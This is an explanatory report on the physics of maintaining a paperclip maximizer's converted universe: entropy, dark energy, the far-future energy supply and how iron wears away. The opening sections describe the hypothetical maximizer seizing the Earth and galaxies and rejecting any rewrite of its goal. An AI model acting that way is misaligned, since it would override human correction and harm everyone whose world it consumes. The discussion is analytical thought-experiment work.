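# Thermodynamic upkeep of a converted universe and far-future limits on computation

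## What the question is and the ideas it needs

A paperclip maximizer is a hypothetical artificial agent that always takes the action it expects to yield the most paperclips. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the idea to argue that a machine far more capable than any human could have a completely arbitrary purpose and would resist attempts to change it. If its programmers gave it such a purpose by mistake, he wrote, it would start turning first the Earth and then growing portions of space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities". In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he stated the more general orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Paperclips stand for any fixed thing an agent might want more of, and other writers have used tiny titanium cubes or molecular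 squiggles instead.

In a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quoted in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, the agent converts "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe into paperclips". This report considers that outcome, in which matter becomes paperclips and not just factories for making them. Factories, fuel, probes and computers are tools, while the maximizer values the finished stock of clips, the *terminal configuration*, for its own sake. Once it has turned everything within reach into clips, does anything in that universe still need to think?

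The standard definition of the agent comes from LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry that the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others edit on the discussion site he founded. There the agent's utility function, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible, grows in direct proportion to the number of paperclips multiplied by how many seconds each one lasts. With N(t) for the number of clips in existence at time t, the agent maximizes the expected value of

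U = ∫ N(t) dt

over the whole life of the universe. This is a *time-weighted count*. One clip that survives a million years is worth as much as a million clips that survive a year each, so durability pays. Not every version has the clock in it. In LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, the agent maximizes the number of squiggles "in its collection", with no mention of how long they last, and the case for upkeep depends a good deal on which goal one picks.

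The maximizer can reach a large but finite stock of matter. *Losing the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the limit at a few billion galaxies, because space is expanding and nothing travels faster than light. *The Social Value of Dark Energy* (2023) also concludes that even a non-biological intelligence could colonise only a small fraction of the universe. Any matter the maximizer sets aside for guards, repair machines and fuel therefore leaves less for paperclips.

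### The argument under test

The argument goes like this:

1. Paperclips decay. Radiation damages them, they slowly deform, and their atoms may not last forever.
2. An agent that counts clip-seconds loses something with every clip it loses, so it will fight the decay.
3. Fighting decay takes intelligence.
4. So even a universe of paperclips would go on thinking, for as long as it held anything worth protecting.

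If this argument worked, the result would be surprising, since people usually treat the paperclip universe as a prime example of a dead one. No published work seems to make the argument in exactly this form, though several come close.

The nearest work is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay. It mainly argues that agents whose goals involve intelligence itself should tend to outcompete agents with a simple goal like making paperclips. It borrows the philosopher Nick Land's idea that drives such as self-preservation and gathering resources start as means and become ends. An obvious objection is that a paperclipper might only have to win once, eliminate its rivals and prevent any further change. The essay replies that holding a whole region of the universe would still take difficult thinking. The winner must watch for novelties, manage the solar system, repair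 itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it cannot fully model. The essay calls this work a "massive cognitive sink", but it offers no physics to support the claim and no estimate of how much thinking the work would take.

Yudkowsky and Soares lean the other way in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI that maximized titanium cubes would probably not need to do deep, reflective thinking "with most of the matter and energy that it has". The passage is about consciousness, and they call their view on it a guess. Because they say only "most", a universe in which one part in a billion goes on thinking would be consistent with both texts. The size of the part that thinks therefore matters as much as whether there is one.

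Thought might also stop for reasons other than decay. *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* (2016) uses a toy intelligence to explore what happens when a machine can rewrite its own utility function, and concludes that the machine eventually does nothing. The usual answer, found in Bostrom and on LessWrong, is that an agent judges any proposed rewrite by its current goal. A paperclipper would reject a rewrite that stopped it wanting paperclips, because it would then make fewer of them. The question about upkeep assumes that answer is right and treats the goal as fixed.

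Then there is a short story, *The Last Paperclip*, whose author wrote it to give the best possible case that a paperclip future could be interesting. Entropy is the enemy that its maximizer can never defeat. Some of its probes are herders, which stop the vast clouds of clips from collapsing under their own gravity into planets, stars or black holes. At the end the surviving probes wait beside a black hole, living off the faint radiation it gives out, then dismantle one another, and the last one turns its own body into clips. Fiction is no evidence about physics, but the ending brings out an awkward fact: the caretakers are raw material too. For an agent that only counts clips, melting down the last herder is the right move. For one that counts clip-seconds, it is right only if the clips made from the herder are worth more than the ones it would have saved. (That comparison is an inference,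 and the story does not make it.)

### Arun's essay

In *Let's make paperclips!*, Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, defends the paperclip world against the charge of dullness on different grounds. He suspects it would be surprisingly rich, because making paperclips would take enormous quantities of steel, which would require mining, interplanetary missions, energy and enough intelligence to coordinate them. It might also need play and art to keep creative thought going. Machines with identical software might cooperate almost perfectly. If the system kept agents with different software and let their approaches compete, there would be variation and selection, and possibly something that worked like friendship or hatred. He cites life on Earth as a precedent, since a bare instruction to multiply led to science and music.

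He then asks who enforces the objective. Without a central authority, machines that put slightly more energy into copying themselves and slightly less into making clips will leave more copies, and clip-making eventually becomes vestigial. With a central controller, the civilization is more like a single body, but some parts still stop serving the whole, as cells do in cancer. The controller may tolerate a few of them where removing them would use more resources than it saves.

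All of this concerns production. Arun writes nothing about decay, entropy or what happens to a paperclip after it is made, so the argument under test is not his. His reasons for expecting thought also seem to stop applying once the last accessible iron is a paperclip, though he does not discuss this, because there is then nothing left to prospect for and no fusion process left to invent. Evolution might keep thought going if it displaced the goal first, but then the conversion would never finish and the question of upkeep would not arise. A reader's comment beneath *The Last Paperclip* gives reasons to doubt that evolution would displace the goal. Evolution needs many generations, while exponential growth fills the reachable universe in a few, and ordinary error-correction can keep copying mistakes to a tiny number.

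### Three things that "upkeep" can mean

Upkeep covers everything done after conversion to keep the terminal configuration intact. People use the word, and words like it, for quite different arrangements.

A gold ring in a dry tomb keeps its shape for thousands of years without anyone tending it. This is *passive stability*, which is durability that comes from materials, shape, temperature and placement. Strictly speaking, it requires no upkeep. Somebody had to choose the gold and the tomb, but no further thought was needed after that.

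*Automatic repair* means detecting and correcting damage by a fixed procedure. A hard disk, for example, stores spare check data in each sector, and when a stored bit flips, the drive detects the mismatch and restores the right value. The procedure never changes, and the drive learns nothing from using it. Automatic repair came up in a forum thread, *Is a paperclipper better than nothing?*, when one commenter suggested that a paperclipper's values would drift over the eons through mutation. Another replied that properly stored digital data does not mutate, and that backups and cryptographic checks could preserve the exact wording of the goal to the end of time "very cheaply". A third pointed to disks, and to the redundancy in the genetic code, as signs that any builder of advanced computers would end up with error correction. They were discussing only the text of a goal, which is small. "Very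 cheaply" doesn't account for repairing a few billion galaxies of metal, or for where the energy would come from after the stars have gone.

*Open-ended thought* is modelling, planning and learning that can deal with cases not provided for in advance. A museum conservator needs it when a fresco has a mould that no handbook describes, because she has to form a hypothesis, test it, and perhaps invent a treatment. The definition does not require consciousness.

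The argument works only if open-ended thought continues after the conversion. The claim that fighting decay takes intelligence is plausible because a clever designer would make better clips and repair machines than a stupid one, but the designer can do all of that work beforehand. If only inert objects remain afterwards, or inert objects and many devices about as sophisticated as a disk drive, then the universe is no longer thinking in any sense that would interest people who find the paperclip future bleak.

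The list of chores in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* looks shorter after full conversion. There is no solar system left to manage, rivals and descendants are a worry only while some exist, and self-repair might be automatic. The strongest item is the last one, threats that the winner cannot fully model, because no one can write a procedure in advance for something they did not foresee. Some damage, though, may be impossible to repair. So open-ended thought is useful only against harms that the maximizer could not anticipate but could still do something about once they arrived. That test follows from the definitions, though none of the authors above states it. Whether anything in the far future passes it depends mostly on physics.

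### Entropy, free energy and heat death

A cooling mug of coffee illustrates the physics. If 250 grams of coffee at 80 °C is left in a kitchen at 20 °C, it cools to 20 °C and passes about 63 kilojoules of heat to the room. All of that energy still exists, but we can no longer use it.

*Entropy* measures this loss. Any state that a person can observe, such as "hot coffee, cool kitchen", corresponds to some number W of microscopic arrangements of the molecules and their motions that would look the same. The entropy of the state is S = k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Coffee cools and never spontaneously reheats because vastly more arrangements look like "everything lukewarm" than like "hot coffee, cool kitchen". Entropy can also be measured in *bits*. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each bit halves the possibilities, so one bit of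 entropy equals k ln 2. The entropy of a thing in bits is roughly the number of such answers needed to identify its exact microscopic state.

*Free energy* is the part of a system's energy that can still do work. An ideal engine running between the hot mug and the kitchen air could extract about 5.7 kilojoules before the coffee reached room temperature. The other 57 kilojoules or so would unavoidably go into the room as heat.

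*Negentropy* is the gap between a system's entropy and the highest entropy it could have. The hot coffee and the kitchen together start about 19 joules per kelvin short of their maximum, or around 2 × 10^24 bits. Multiplying that number of bits by kT ln 2, where T is the kitchen's temperature in kelvins, gives the 5.7 kilojoules again. (These figures are textbook arithmetic and assume a kitchen large enough not to warm up.) So negentropy and free energy describe the same reserve in different units, and the temperature of the surroundings sets the conversion factor. kT ln 2 is also Landauer's bound, the least heat a machine must release when it erases one bit, which is why repair uses free energy.

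An engine that runs on the temperature difference between hot coffee and a kitchen stops for good once the two are at the same temperature. *Heat death* is the same condition across the whole universe: no free energy remains to do work. Milan Ćirković's *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* traces the idea to the physicist Hermann Helmholtz in 1854. Despite the name, the universe would be extremely cold. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), present evidence suggests that space will keep expanding at an accelerating rate while the density of matter falls towards zero, a fate known as the "big freeze". The highest-entropy state of such a universe would not be a uniform gas.

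The mug keeps its shape after the coffee has gone cold. It is not at maximum entropy either, and heat death in the full sense would destroy mugs and paperclips alike. But the mug takes enormously longer to lose its shape than the coffee takes to cool. In the same way, a paperclip might outlast the last free energy in its neighbourhood. Knowing that "entropy always wins" is therefore not enough to tell whether an object will lose its shape before or after the free energy around it runs out.

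### Physical eschatology

The study of the far future using known physics is called physical eschatology, from the Greek for "last". Ćirković credits Martin Rees with the first astrophysical use of "eschatology", in the title of a 1969 article, and Fred Adams and Gregory Laughlin with applying the full phrase to the field in 1997. Its results appear in ordinary journals such as *Reviews of Modern Physics*. Ćirković, following the philosopher Karl Popper, says that these forecasts assume the laws of physics are both accurate and complete, which no observation can establish. The estimates have also changed within a working lifetime. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave hopeful early figures for a universe that expands forever, but *Cosmology and Philosophy* (2025) reports that later work had to revise them downwards.

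## The future supply of energy and the lowest temperature available

Repairing paperclips takes free energy, and by Landauer's bound, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit falls as the surroundings get colder. Any plan for upkeep therefore depends on how much fuel the far future holds and how cold the sky can get. Astronomers can say a fair amount about both if dark energy, the unknown component that accelerates cosmic expansion, stays constant. As of late 2026, they are less sure that it does than they were a few years ago.

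### What runs out, and when

Dyson drew up a timetable for an ever-expanding universe in his 1979 paper *Time Without End*, and Adams and Laughlin revisited the subject in *A Dying Universe*. The table gives round figures from this literature, except for the black-hole lifetimes, which are standard calculations from Stephen Hawking's formula.

| Years from now | Event | Main free energy left |
|---|---|---|
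| 10^13 to 10^14 | The smallest stars burn out and the last gas for new ones runs out | Heat in dead stars, rare collisions |
| 10^15 | Passing stars have pulled most planets away from their suns | The same, much reduced |
| 10^19 to 10^20 | Galaxies break up | Black holes |
| 10^67 | Black holes with the Sun's mass finish evaporating | Larger black holes |
| 10^94 | Black holes of a billion suns finish evaporating | The very largest black holes |
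| 10^100 | Black holes of a hundred billion suns finish evaporating | Almost nothing |

According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), most star formation dies out over one to ten billion years, much sooner than the time in the first row. But the smallest stars burn their hydrogen so slowly that they shine for trillions of years. A star like the Sun leaves behind a white dwarf, a dense remnant that has no fuel and cools like the mug of coffee.

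Galaxies break up through chance encounters between stars. When two stars pass close to each other, they exchange energy, so one speeds up and the other slows down. Each encounter has a small effect, but over 10^19 years most stars gain enough speed to escape, and the rest sink towards the black hole at the centre.

Black holes are the last large store of energy because they leak so slowly. A hole gives off faint radiation at a temperature that falls as its mass rises, and its lifetime grows with the cube of its mass. The biggest are not even shrinking yet. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković calculate that a hole of a billion suns stays colder than the radiation around it for another 520 billion years, and until then it takes in more than it gives out. (If protons decay, ordinary matter may be gone long before the black holes are.)

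All these dates assume that nobody interferes, but a maximizer would interfere a great deal. Stars are mostly hydrogen and steel is mostly iron, so turning stars into paperclips means fusing hydrogen into iron. This releases about 0.9% of the hydrogen's mass as energy and leaves almost no nuclear energy to extract, because iron nuclei have nearly the lowest energy per nucleon of any element. Converting a whole galaxy would therefore use up its nuclear fuel, and the maximizer would have to deliberately set aside whatever energy it needed for later upkeep.

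It could keep black holes as fuel tanks, since the mass inside one eventually comes back out as radiation. Large ones would make very poor tanks. A hole with the Sun's mass emits about 10^-28 watts, and a hole of a billion suns emits a billion billion times less. (The literature on the far future doesn't discuss paperclips, so this and the point about iron are inferences from standard physics.)

### How dark energy cuts the universe into islands

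Constant dark energy acts as a weak repulsion that grows with distance. A mass M pulls on an object at distance r with an acceleration GM/r², where G is Newton's constant. Dark energy pushes the same object away at H²r, where H is the expansion rate that the universe settles into once dark energy dominates, about one part in 17 billion per year. The two are equal at

r = (GM/H²)^(1/3)

Matter well inside this distance can stay together for good, and matter beyond it drifts off. The Milky Way, Andromeda and their small companions have a combined mass of roughly 10^43 kilograms, which gives a distance of about 6 million light years. Andromeda is 2.5 million light years away, so it stays. The Virgo Cluster has perhaps two hundred times as much mass and holds on to things out to about 36 million light years, but it is some 54 million light years from here, so it and the Milky Way will probably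 part. (This is textbook arithmetic with rounded masses.)

Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, draw the boundary wider, around the local supercluster out to 10 megaparsecs, or 33 million light years. With either boundary, unbound objects outside it separate exponentially, their distances multiplying by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. By Krauss and Starkman's figures, space carries objects away at the speed of light at a distance of about 18 billion light years. A signal sent today towards anything beyond this distance, called the cosmic horizon, will never arrive.

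As a galaxy approaches the horizon, its light reaches the observer increasingly stretched and faint, so nobody would see it cross. Krauss and Starkman calculate that in roughly 150 billion years the light from everything outside the supercluster will have stretched by more than a factor of 5,000, and that each further 150 billion years will stretch it by another factor of 5,000. After a little more than two trillion years the total passes 10^53. By then even the most energetic gamma ray will have a wavelength longer than the horizon is wide, and no instrument could detect it.

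Their derivation calculates how long an object at the edge of the supercluster takes to drift out to the horizon distance, but it writes 10 megaparsecs as 3 × 10^22 metres, which is ten times too small. The drift takes closer to 115 billion years. The factor of 5,000 per 150 billion years is still correct as a rate, because it depends only on how fast dark energy stretches space.

For a maximizer spread over a few billion galaxies, this means that the clips end up in a huge number of separate piles, with no way to send fuel, spare parts or warnings between them. The maximizer has to move anything it wants to transfer between clusters early, while there is still time to cross the gap. Sandberg and his co-authors similarly argue that communication across intergalactic distances becomes impossible for civilizations in general, though decisions made before launch could still bind the colonies.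 The maximizer would also have to settle its repair instructions before launch.

Isolation has an upside for the maximizer. Open-ended thought earns its keep only against dangers that nobody foresaw, and one obvious source of those is a rival arriving from elsewhere. Once the other clusters are beyond the horizon, no rival can arrive from them. Surprises can still come from inside the island, but the island is finite, and the maximizer has already turned most of it into clips. (Again, this is an inference. Krauss and Starkman were writing about living things that want to go on learning, and for them the same isolation is bad news.)

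### The coldest the sky can get

The cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang, has a temperature of 2.7 K today. Its temperature falls in step with the growth of distances, so if distances double, it halves. With no dark energy it would go on falling towards absolute zero for ever. Constant dark energy puts a floor under it, because a cosmic horizon gives off faint radiation of its own, much as a black hole's horizon does. The temperature of that radiation, the de Sitter temperature, is

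T = ħH/(2πk)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Sandberg and colleagues put it at 2.67 × 10^-30 K. That value uses today's expansion rate, and the slightly slower rate of the far future would bring it to about 2.2 × 10^-30 K, a difference too small to affect anything that follows. Heat this cold barely resembles radiation in the everyday sense: its typical wavelength is about 10^27 metres, several times the distance to the horizon.

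The background will cool from 2.7 K to the floor once distances have grown by a factor of about 10^30, or e^69. At roughly 17 billion years for each factor of e, that takes about 1.2 trillion years. Sandberg and colleagues give about 1.4 trillion, although their formula yields between 1.0 and 1.2 trillion, depending on the expansion rate used. On any of these figures, the sky reaches its lowest temperature while small stars are still burning. An island that still contains stars will be much warmer than the floor, but one whose stars the maximizer has already dismantled could come closer to it.

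A machine gets rid of waste heat by radiating it, and it can't cool below the temperature of the bath it radiates into. Krauss and Starkman argue that a radiator would absorb the horizon radiation and settle at its temperature. A refrigerator could make part of the machine colder, but running it takes at least as much work as the machine saves by erasing its bits at a lower temperature.

The radiation never fades, but it cannot serve as fuel once everything has cooled to its temperature, because an engine needs a temperature difference. Krauss and Starkman argue that chilling an object and running an engine on the heat that flows back into it would use more free energy than the engine could recover. They add a deeper reason, which is that the radiation's energy is of the kind that belongs to dark energy and not to an ordinary bath of heat, so nobody could extract it for useful work without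 tapping the energy of empty space.

If dark energy is constant, each island has a finite stock of fuel, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is fixed. Krauss and Starkman also argue that collectable energy is finite in every expanding universe, but the fixed minimum depends on dark energy staying exactly as it is.

### Is dark energy constant?

Physicists describe dark energy by a number called w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If w is exactly −1, the density never changes. Above −1 the density thins out as space expands, and below −1 it grows. To test for change, cosmologists usually fit

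w = w0 + wa(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. A true constant has w0 = −1 and wa = 0.

The recent doubts come largely from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI). It measures cosmic distances using a faint regularity in the spacing of galaxies, left by sound waves in the early universe. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim et al., 2025) used three years of observations covering more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Constant dark energy fit the DESI distances well, but the parameter values it required disagreed mildly, at 2.3σ, with those from the microwave background. Letting w vary eased the disagreement, and it fit the two data sets together better than constant dark energy did, at 3.1σ. Noise alone would produce a 3σ deviation about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually wait for 5σ before they claim a discovery.

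Type Ia supernovae, a kind of exploding star, provide a third set of distances, and the strength of the preference for change depended on which supernova catalogue the team used. It was 2.8σ with Pantheon+, 3.8σ with Union3 and 4.2σ with the Dark Energy Survey's. The last figure got most of the attention and was the first to drop, when the recalibration in *The Dark Energy Survey Supernova Program* (2025) lowered it to 3.2σ. The odds in favour of change were then about 5 to 1, which is only a weak preference by the usual thresholds. The supernova results on their own had moved by less than 0.2σ, but the combined figure moved by a full σ because each kind of data constrains a different combination of w0 and wa. A small change in one can therefore shift the values that fit them all.

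Other corrections raised the statistical significance in some cases and lowered it in others. A supernova's brightness depends slightly on the mass of its home galaxy, and more than half of the supernovae in the Union3 analysis had no measured mass for theirs. The original team had filled the gaps with standard values, and the value for nearby galaxies was too high. *Union3.1* (Hoyt, Rubin and colleagues, 2026) measured the masses consistently and found the opposite error in Pantheon+. The corrections lowered Union3 from 3.8σ to 3.4σ and raised Pantheon+ from 2.8σ to 3.2σ. A follow-up, *Banana Split* (Rubin, Hoyt and colleagues, 2026), treated the supernovae as two populations instead of one and got about 3σ.

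*Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest combined sample so far, with 2,884 likely supernovae from Pantheon+ and the Dark Energy Survey. Together with the other data, this sample favours dark energy that changes over time at 3.3σ, or 3.1σ by a different statistical method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalises a theory for having extra adjustable numbers, again gives only weak support.

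The catalogues now agree much better than they did in 2025, which makes a gross error in any one of them less likely. But the analyses share many of the same supernovae, the same DESI distances and much the same microwave-background data, so their agreement is weaker evidence for changing dark energy than agreement between independent analyses would be. A more useful check is to leave the supernovae out. Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes*, did this with the full Dark Energy Survey, which also tracks how galaxies cluster and how their gravity bends light. They found evidence for change at 3.0σ with all the data and 2.6σ without supernovae. The survey's own data, without DESI or the microwave background, gave 2.2σ.

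Some astronomers already believe that the universe's expansion differs from what theory predicts. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, calls herself "very convinced" of this in *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026). The data so far give only a hint of a difference, at about 3σ, which has neither disappeared nor grown as the data have improved. DESI has now mapped more than 47 million galaxies and quasars. The analysis of the full five years of data is expected in 2027, according to the Czech report *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* (volny.centrum.cz), while the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна reports that it will run into 2028.

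Even a firm detection would not settle what happens in the far future, because the formula for w is a convenient fit to the past and is unreliable when extrapolated. With Camilleri and colleagues' preferred values (w0 = −0.86 and wa = −0.60), w would pass −1/3 by the time distances had grown by about 90%, and dark energy would then stop speeding up the expansion. After that, w would keep rising without limit, which makes no physical sense.

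If dark energy thins out slowly and w stays below −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and the islands stay isolated. But the lowest available temperature drops, because the horizon's temperature falls with the expansion rate. If dark energy fades entirely, there is no permanent minimum temperature or permanent horizon. A maximizer could then wait for ever colder surroundings, which makes Dyson's hopes for endless thought worth reconsidering.

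### If the universe collapses

Dark energy could also become negative and pull instead of push. The expansion would then stop and reverse, and the universe would end in a big crunch. Schilling calls this a remote possibility.

Luu, Qiu and Tye estimate when the scenario would occur in *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025). In their model, dark energy combines a negative constant with a positive contribution from an extremely light hypothetical particle called an axion. The axion contribution dominates now, but as it fades, the negative constant takes over and the universe contracts. When they fit the model to Dark Energy Survey data, they get a lifespan of about 33.3 billion years.

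The paper defines the crunch as the universe's end and gives that figure as its lifespan, so the count starts at the Big Bang, though some press accounts start it from now. The universe is 13.8 billion years old, which leaves about 19.5 billion. Luu, Qiu and Tye stress that the result depends on w having been above −1 in recent times and on their axion model being right. The evidence for the first condition is weak, at about 3σ, and the second has no independent support.

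Similar forecasts are more than twenty years old. An axion model in *Supergravity, Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* put the likely collapse within the next 10 to 20 billion years. *Dark Energy and the Fate of the Universe* argues more generally that many models of slowly fading dark energy still match the observations with a tiny negative constant added. In one example, the dark energy halves in about 10 billion years and drops to a ninth of its present density in 50 billion. A negative constant of that size would then begin to outweigh it. A smaller one would take longer, so no measurement of the present expansion can rule out a collapse that comes late enough.

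An early collapse would change the upkeep problem. On Luu, Qiu and Tye's figures, the universe would end in about 20 billion years, before anything in the table happened. Small stars would still be shining, and there would be no time to wait trillions of years for a colder sky. A clip would only have to last until the collapse, so slow forms of damage would hardly matter. For an agent that counts clip-seconds, making clips quickly would be more important than making them last forever, because a clip finished 10 billion years from now would have lost half its possible life.

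No repair would save the clips at the end. As space shrinks, the background radiation heats up again, and it reaches the melting point of iron when distances have fallen to about 1/660 of their present size. Until then the maximizer might have more to think about than in the endless universe, since contraction would bring the scattered islands back towards one another, along with anything living in the parts that it never reached. (The melting point and the effects on upkeep are arithmetic and inference, and the collapse models deal only with the cosmology.)

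## How unattended objects lose their shape

A one-gram paperclip of pure iron contains about 10^22 atoms. Straightened out, it is a wire about 16 centimetres long and one millimetre thick, with about 5 square centimetres of surface. If nobody maintains it, dust near the Sun would wear it away in roughly 20 million years. In a cold, empty universe, it might keep its shape for 10^65 years or far longer, depending on a quantum process that nobody has measured in iron.

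### Cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei, mostly hydrogen and helium, that cross space at close to the speed of light. One that hits an iron atom can knock it out of its place in the crystal, and that atom then knocks out others. The cascade stops when no moving atom has enough energy to displace another. The minimum energy needed to displace an iron atom averages about 40 electronvolts (eV), according to *Calculation and verification of neutron irradiation damage with differential cross sections* (2019), while breaking a chemical bond takes a few eV. The standard formula for the number of displaced atoms divides the available energy by twice this threshold and multiplies by 0.8, so 100,000 eV displaces 1,000 atoms.

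*Benchmarking inscribed matter probes* (Hippke, Leyland and Learned, 2017) estimates the damage to a message sent between the stars as a solid object. It assumes a flux of 11 particles per square centimetre per second, a tenth of which hit something inside the object. That gives about 10^8 cascades a year in each cubic centimetre. Each cascade moves fewer than 1,000 atoms, so fewer than 10^11 of the 10^23 atoms in that volume move each year, and an average atom moves about once in a trillion years.

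Even that is probably too fast, because many displaced atoms fall straight back and the standard formula leaves this out. Meigo, Matsuda and Iwamoto (2019) fired 3-billion-eV protons at very cold copper and used the change in its electrical resistance to measure the damage. Their preliminary result was about a third of what the formula predicts.

Moving atoms inside a wire need not change its shape unless the wire is under stress. In *Fast low-temperature irradiation creep driven by athermal defect dynamics*, Feichtmayer, Boleininger and colleagues (2024) stretched tungsten wires thinner than a human hair and fired tungsten ions at them. The wires never got hotter than 100 °C, too cold for tungsten to creep from heat alone, but the force holding them taut began to drop within minutes. The beam damaged only 4% of the wire's volume, and from the size of the drop the team inferred that all the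 stress there, up to 2 gigapascals, had vanished. In their simulation, most of the relaxation happens by the time atoms have moved an average of 0.3 times each. An adjusted version of the model also fits measurements on tungsten at 20 K, so cold storage would not prevent this kind of creep.

The machine that bends a paperclip leaves stress locked in the metal. If iron behaves like tungsten, cosmic rays at today's levels would release that stress in about 300 billion years. The bends would barely move, because a stress of 200 megapascals stretches steel by only one part in a thousand.

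### Dust, gas and collisions

Dust is a more urgent problem. Hippke and his co-authors cite an erosion rate of 22 micrometres per million years for iron meteorites in the solar system, which would wear through the clip's half-millimetre radius in about 23 million years. They estimate that the rate in interstellar space is a million times lower, so the clip would last about 2 × 10^13 years there.

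Other published rates are much higher. The same paper assumes a rate about 45 times as fast for an aluminium shield. *The Asteroid-Comet Continuum* (2022) uses a lunar value of 10^-8 metres a year, which would erode the clip away in 50,000 years. Rates for rock are a poor guide to metal, though, because rock shatters. *Meteoroid impacts onto asteroids* (2014) considers a 15-microgram grain that throws 0.3 grams off a stony body, 20,000 times the grain's mass, though that is a deliberately high assumption.

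Meteorites provide a check on these erosion rates. Cosmic rays create rare isotopes in exposed metal, and researchers count these to estimate how long a piece has been in space. *Meteoroid impacts onto asteroids* reports that stony meteorites rarely show more than 100 million years of exposure. Iron meteorites often show several hundred million, and *On the periodic clustering of cosmic ray exposure ages of iron meteorites* lists one, Clark County, at 1,420 million. Over that time, it would have lost about 3 centimetres from its surface at 22 micrometres per million years, or 14 metres at the lunar rate. The slower rate is more plausible for iron.

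A paperclip is much thinner than a meteorite, however, so a single hit could ruin it. A 15-microgram grain, about a quarter of a millimetre across, carries 3 joules at 20 kilometres per second, which is probably enough to cut the wire or notch it badly.

The thin wind of particles from a star also wears metal away. *Dusty Planetary Systems* (2012) gives a rate of at most about 0.2 ångströms a year at the Earth's distance from the Sun, with estimates differing by a factor of a hundred. The clip would last 25 million to 2.5 billion years there, and nine hundred times as long at thirty times the distance.

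Slow gas barely erodes solid objects. *Thermodynamics and Charging of Interstellar Iron Nanoparticles* (Hensley and Draine, 2016) gives 4.07 eV as the energy needed to remove one atom from solid iron, and a hydrogen atom moving at 20 kilometres per second carries only about 2 eV. But according to Hippke and his co-authors, a quartz surface travelling at a tenth of the speed of light loses 0.1 millimetres to dust for every 3.3 light years, so clips should drift along with their surroundings.

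### Which hazards outlast the conversion

Most of these hazards come from stars, or from gas and dust that a maximizer would want as raw material. Once it has dismantled the stars, there is no stellar wind. Exploding stars produce most of a galaxy's cosmic rays, and the galaxy's magnetic field holds on to them for only some ten million years, so the supply dwindles soon after the last explosion. (These are standard astrophysical estimates, applied here to a case that astronomers have had no reason to discuss.)

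Few other disturbances remain. Particles will still arrive from galaxies that the maximizer never reached, until cosmic expansion takes away their energy. Iron contains traces of radioactive elements, but refining can remove them before the wire is made into clips. Black holes end in a burst of hot radiation, which Dyson puts at about 10^31 ergs, or 10^24 joules. That would warm a clip a million kilometres away by at most 30 degrees and would do nothing to one a light year away.

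The clips themselves may be the worst remaining source of dust. If two collide at high speed, the fragments hit other clips. The maximizer should therefore take some care to arrange its stock in a way that prevents the first collision.

### Heat

Atoms in a solid vibrate constantly, and now and then one gathers enough energy to break away from its neighbours. The Arrhenius formula gives the rate:

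rate = ν exp(−E/kT)

Here ν is roughly the atom's attempt frequency, E is the energy it needs, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Because the exponent is proportional to E/T, modest cooling has an enormous effect.

Evaporation follows this pattern. In Hensley and Draine's formula, the vapour pressure of iron depends mainly on exp(−47,180/T), with T in kelvins. At 1,200 K, a red heat, the clip would evaporate in about 50 years. At room temperature it would lose one atom every 10^31 years. At today's background temperature of 2.7 K, the wait for the first atom is around 10^7,550 years. (The times are arithmetic from their formula, which they fitted to much hotter iron.)

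The mathematical physicist John Baez argues in *The End of the Universe* (2016) that even this doesn't make iron permanent. Matter at a fixed temperature settles into whatever state minimises E − TS, its energy minus temperature times entropy. Separate atoms have more energy than a solid lump, but they also have more entropy, and the entropy difference grows with the space available to them. In a universe that keeps expanding but stops cooling, the entropy term eventually outweighs the energy term, and everything breaks up into separate particles. Baez says he does not know how fast. Extrapolating Hensley and Draine's formula to the de Sitter temperature gives a very crude estimate of about 10^(10^34) years, long enough that other processes could destroy the iron first.

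Atoms can also change places inside the metal, and this diffusion can alter a clip's shape without removing any iron. With a textbook activation energy of 2.6 eV, an iron atom changes places about two thousand times a second at 1,000 K, once in 6 × 10^19 years at room temperature, and once in 10^4,800 years at 2.7 K. Atoms on the surface have fewer neighbours and move more easily, so sharp edges would become rounded first.

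A drawback of cold storage is that healing also needs heat. Feichtmayer and colleagues estimate that an empty site in tungsten's crystal takes about a year on average to move, even at 100 °C, so radiation damage accumulates in a very cold clip.

Because atoms diffuse, whether an object counts as solid depends on the timescale. A note in *Solidity of viscous liquids. IV. Density fluctuations* explains that any crystal above absolute zero contains misplaced atoms, and that only finite energy barriers stop them from moving. A metal cube on a table will therefore eventually slump into a flat slab.

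Sausset, Biroli and Kurchan (2010), in *Do solids flow?*, go further and argue that even a flawless crystal flows under any sideways stress, however small. The stressed crystal has more energy than an unstressed one, so a small region can lower its energy by snapping back into its relaxed arrangement. Forming the region's edge takes energy, which random thermal motion has to supply before the region can grow. The energy needed rises so steeply as the stress falls that the crystal's viscosity approaches infinity. *Shear-Induced Phase Behavior and Topological Defects in Two-Dimensional Crystals* (2023) treats the basic result as established.

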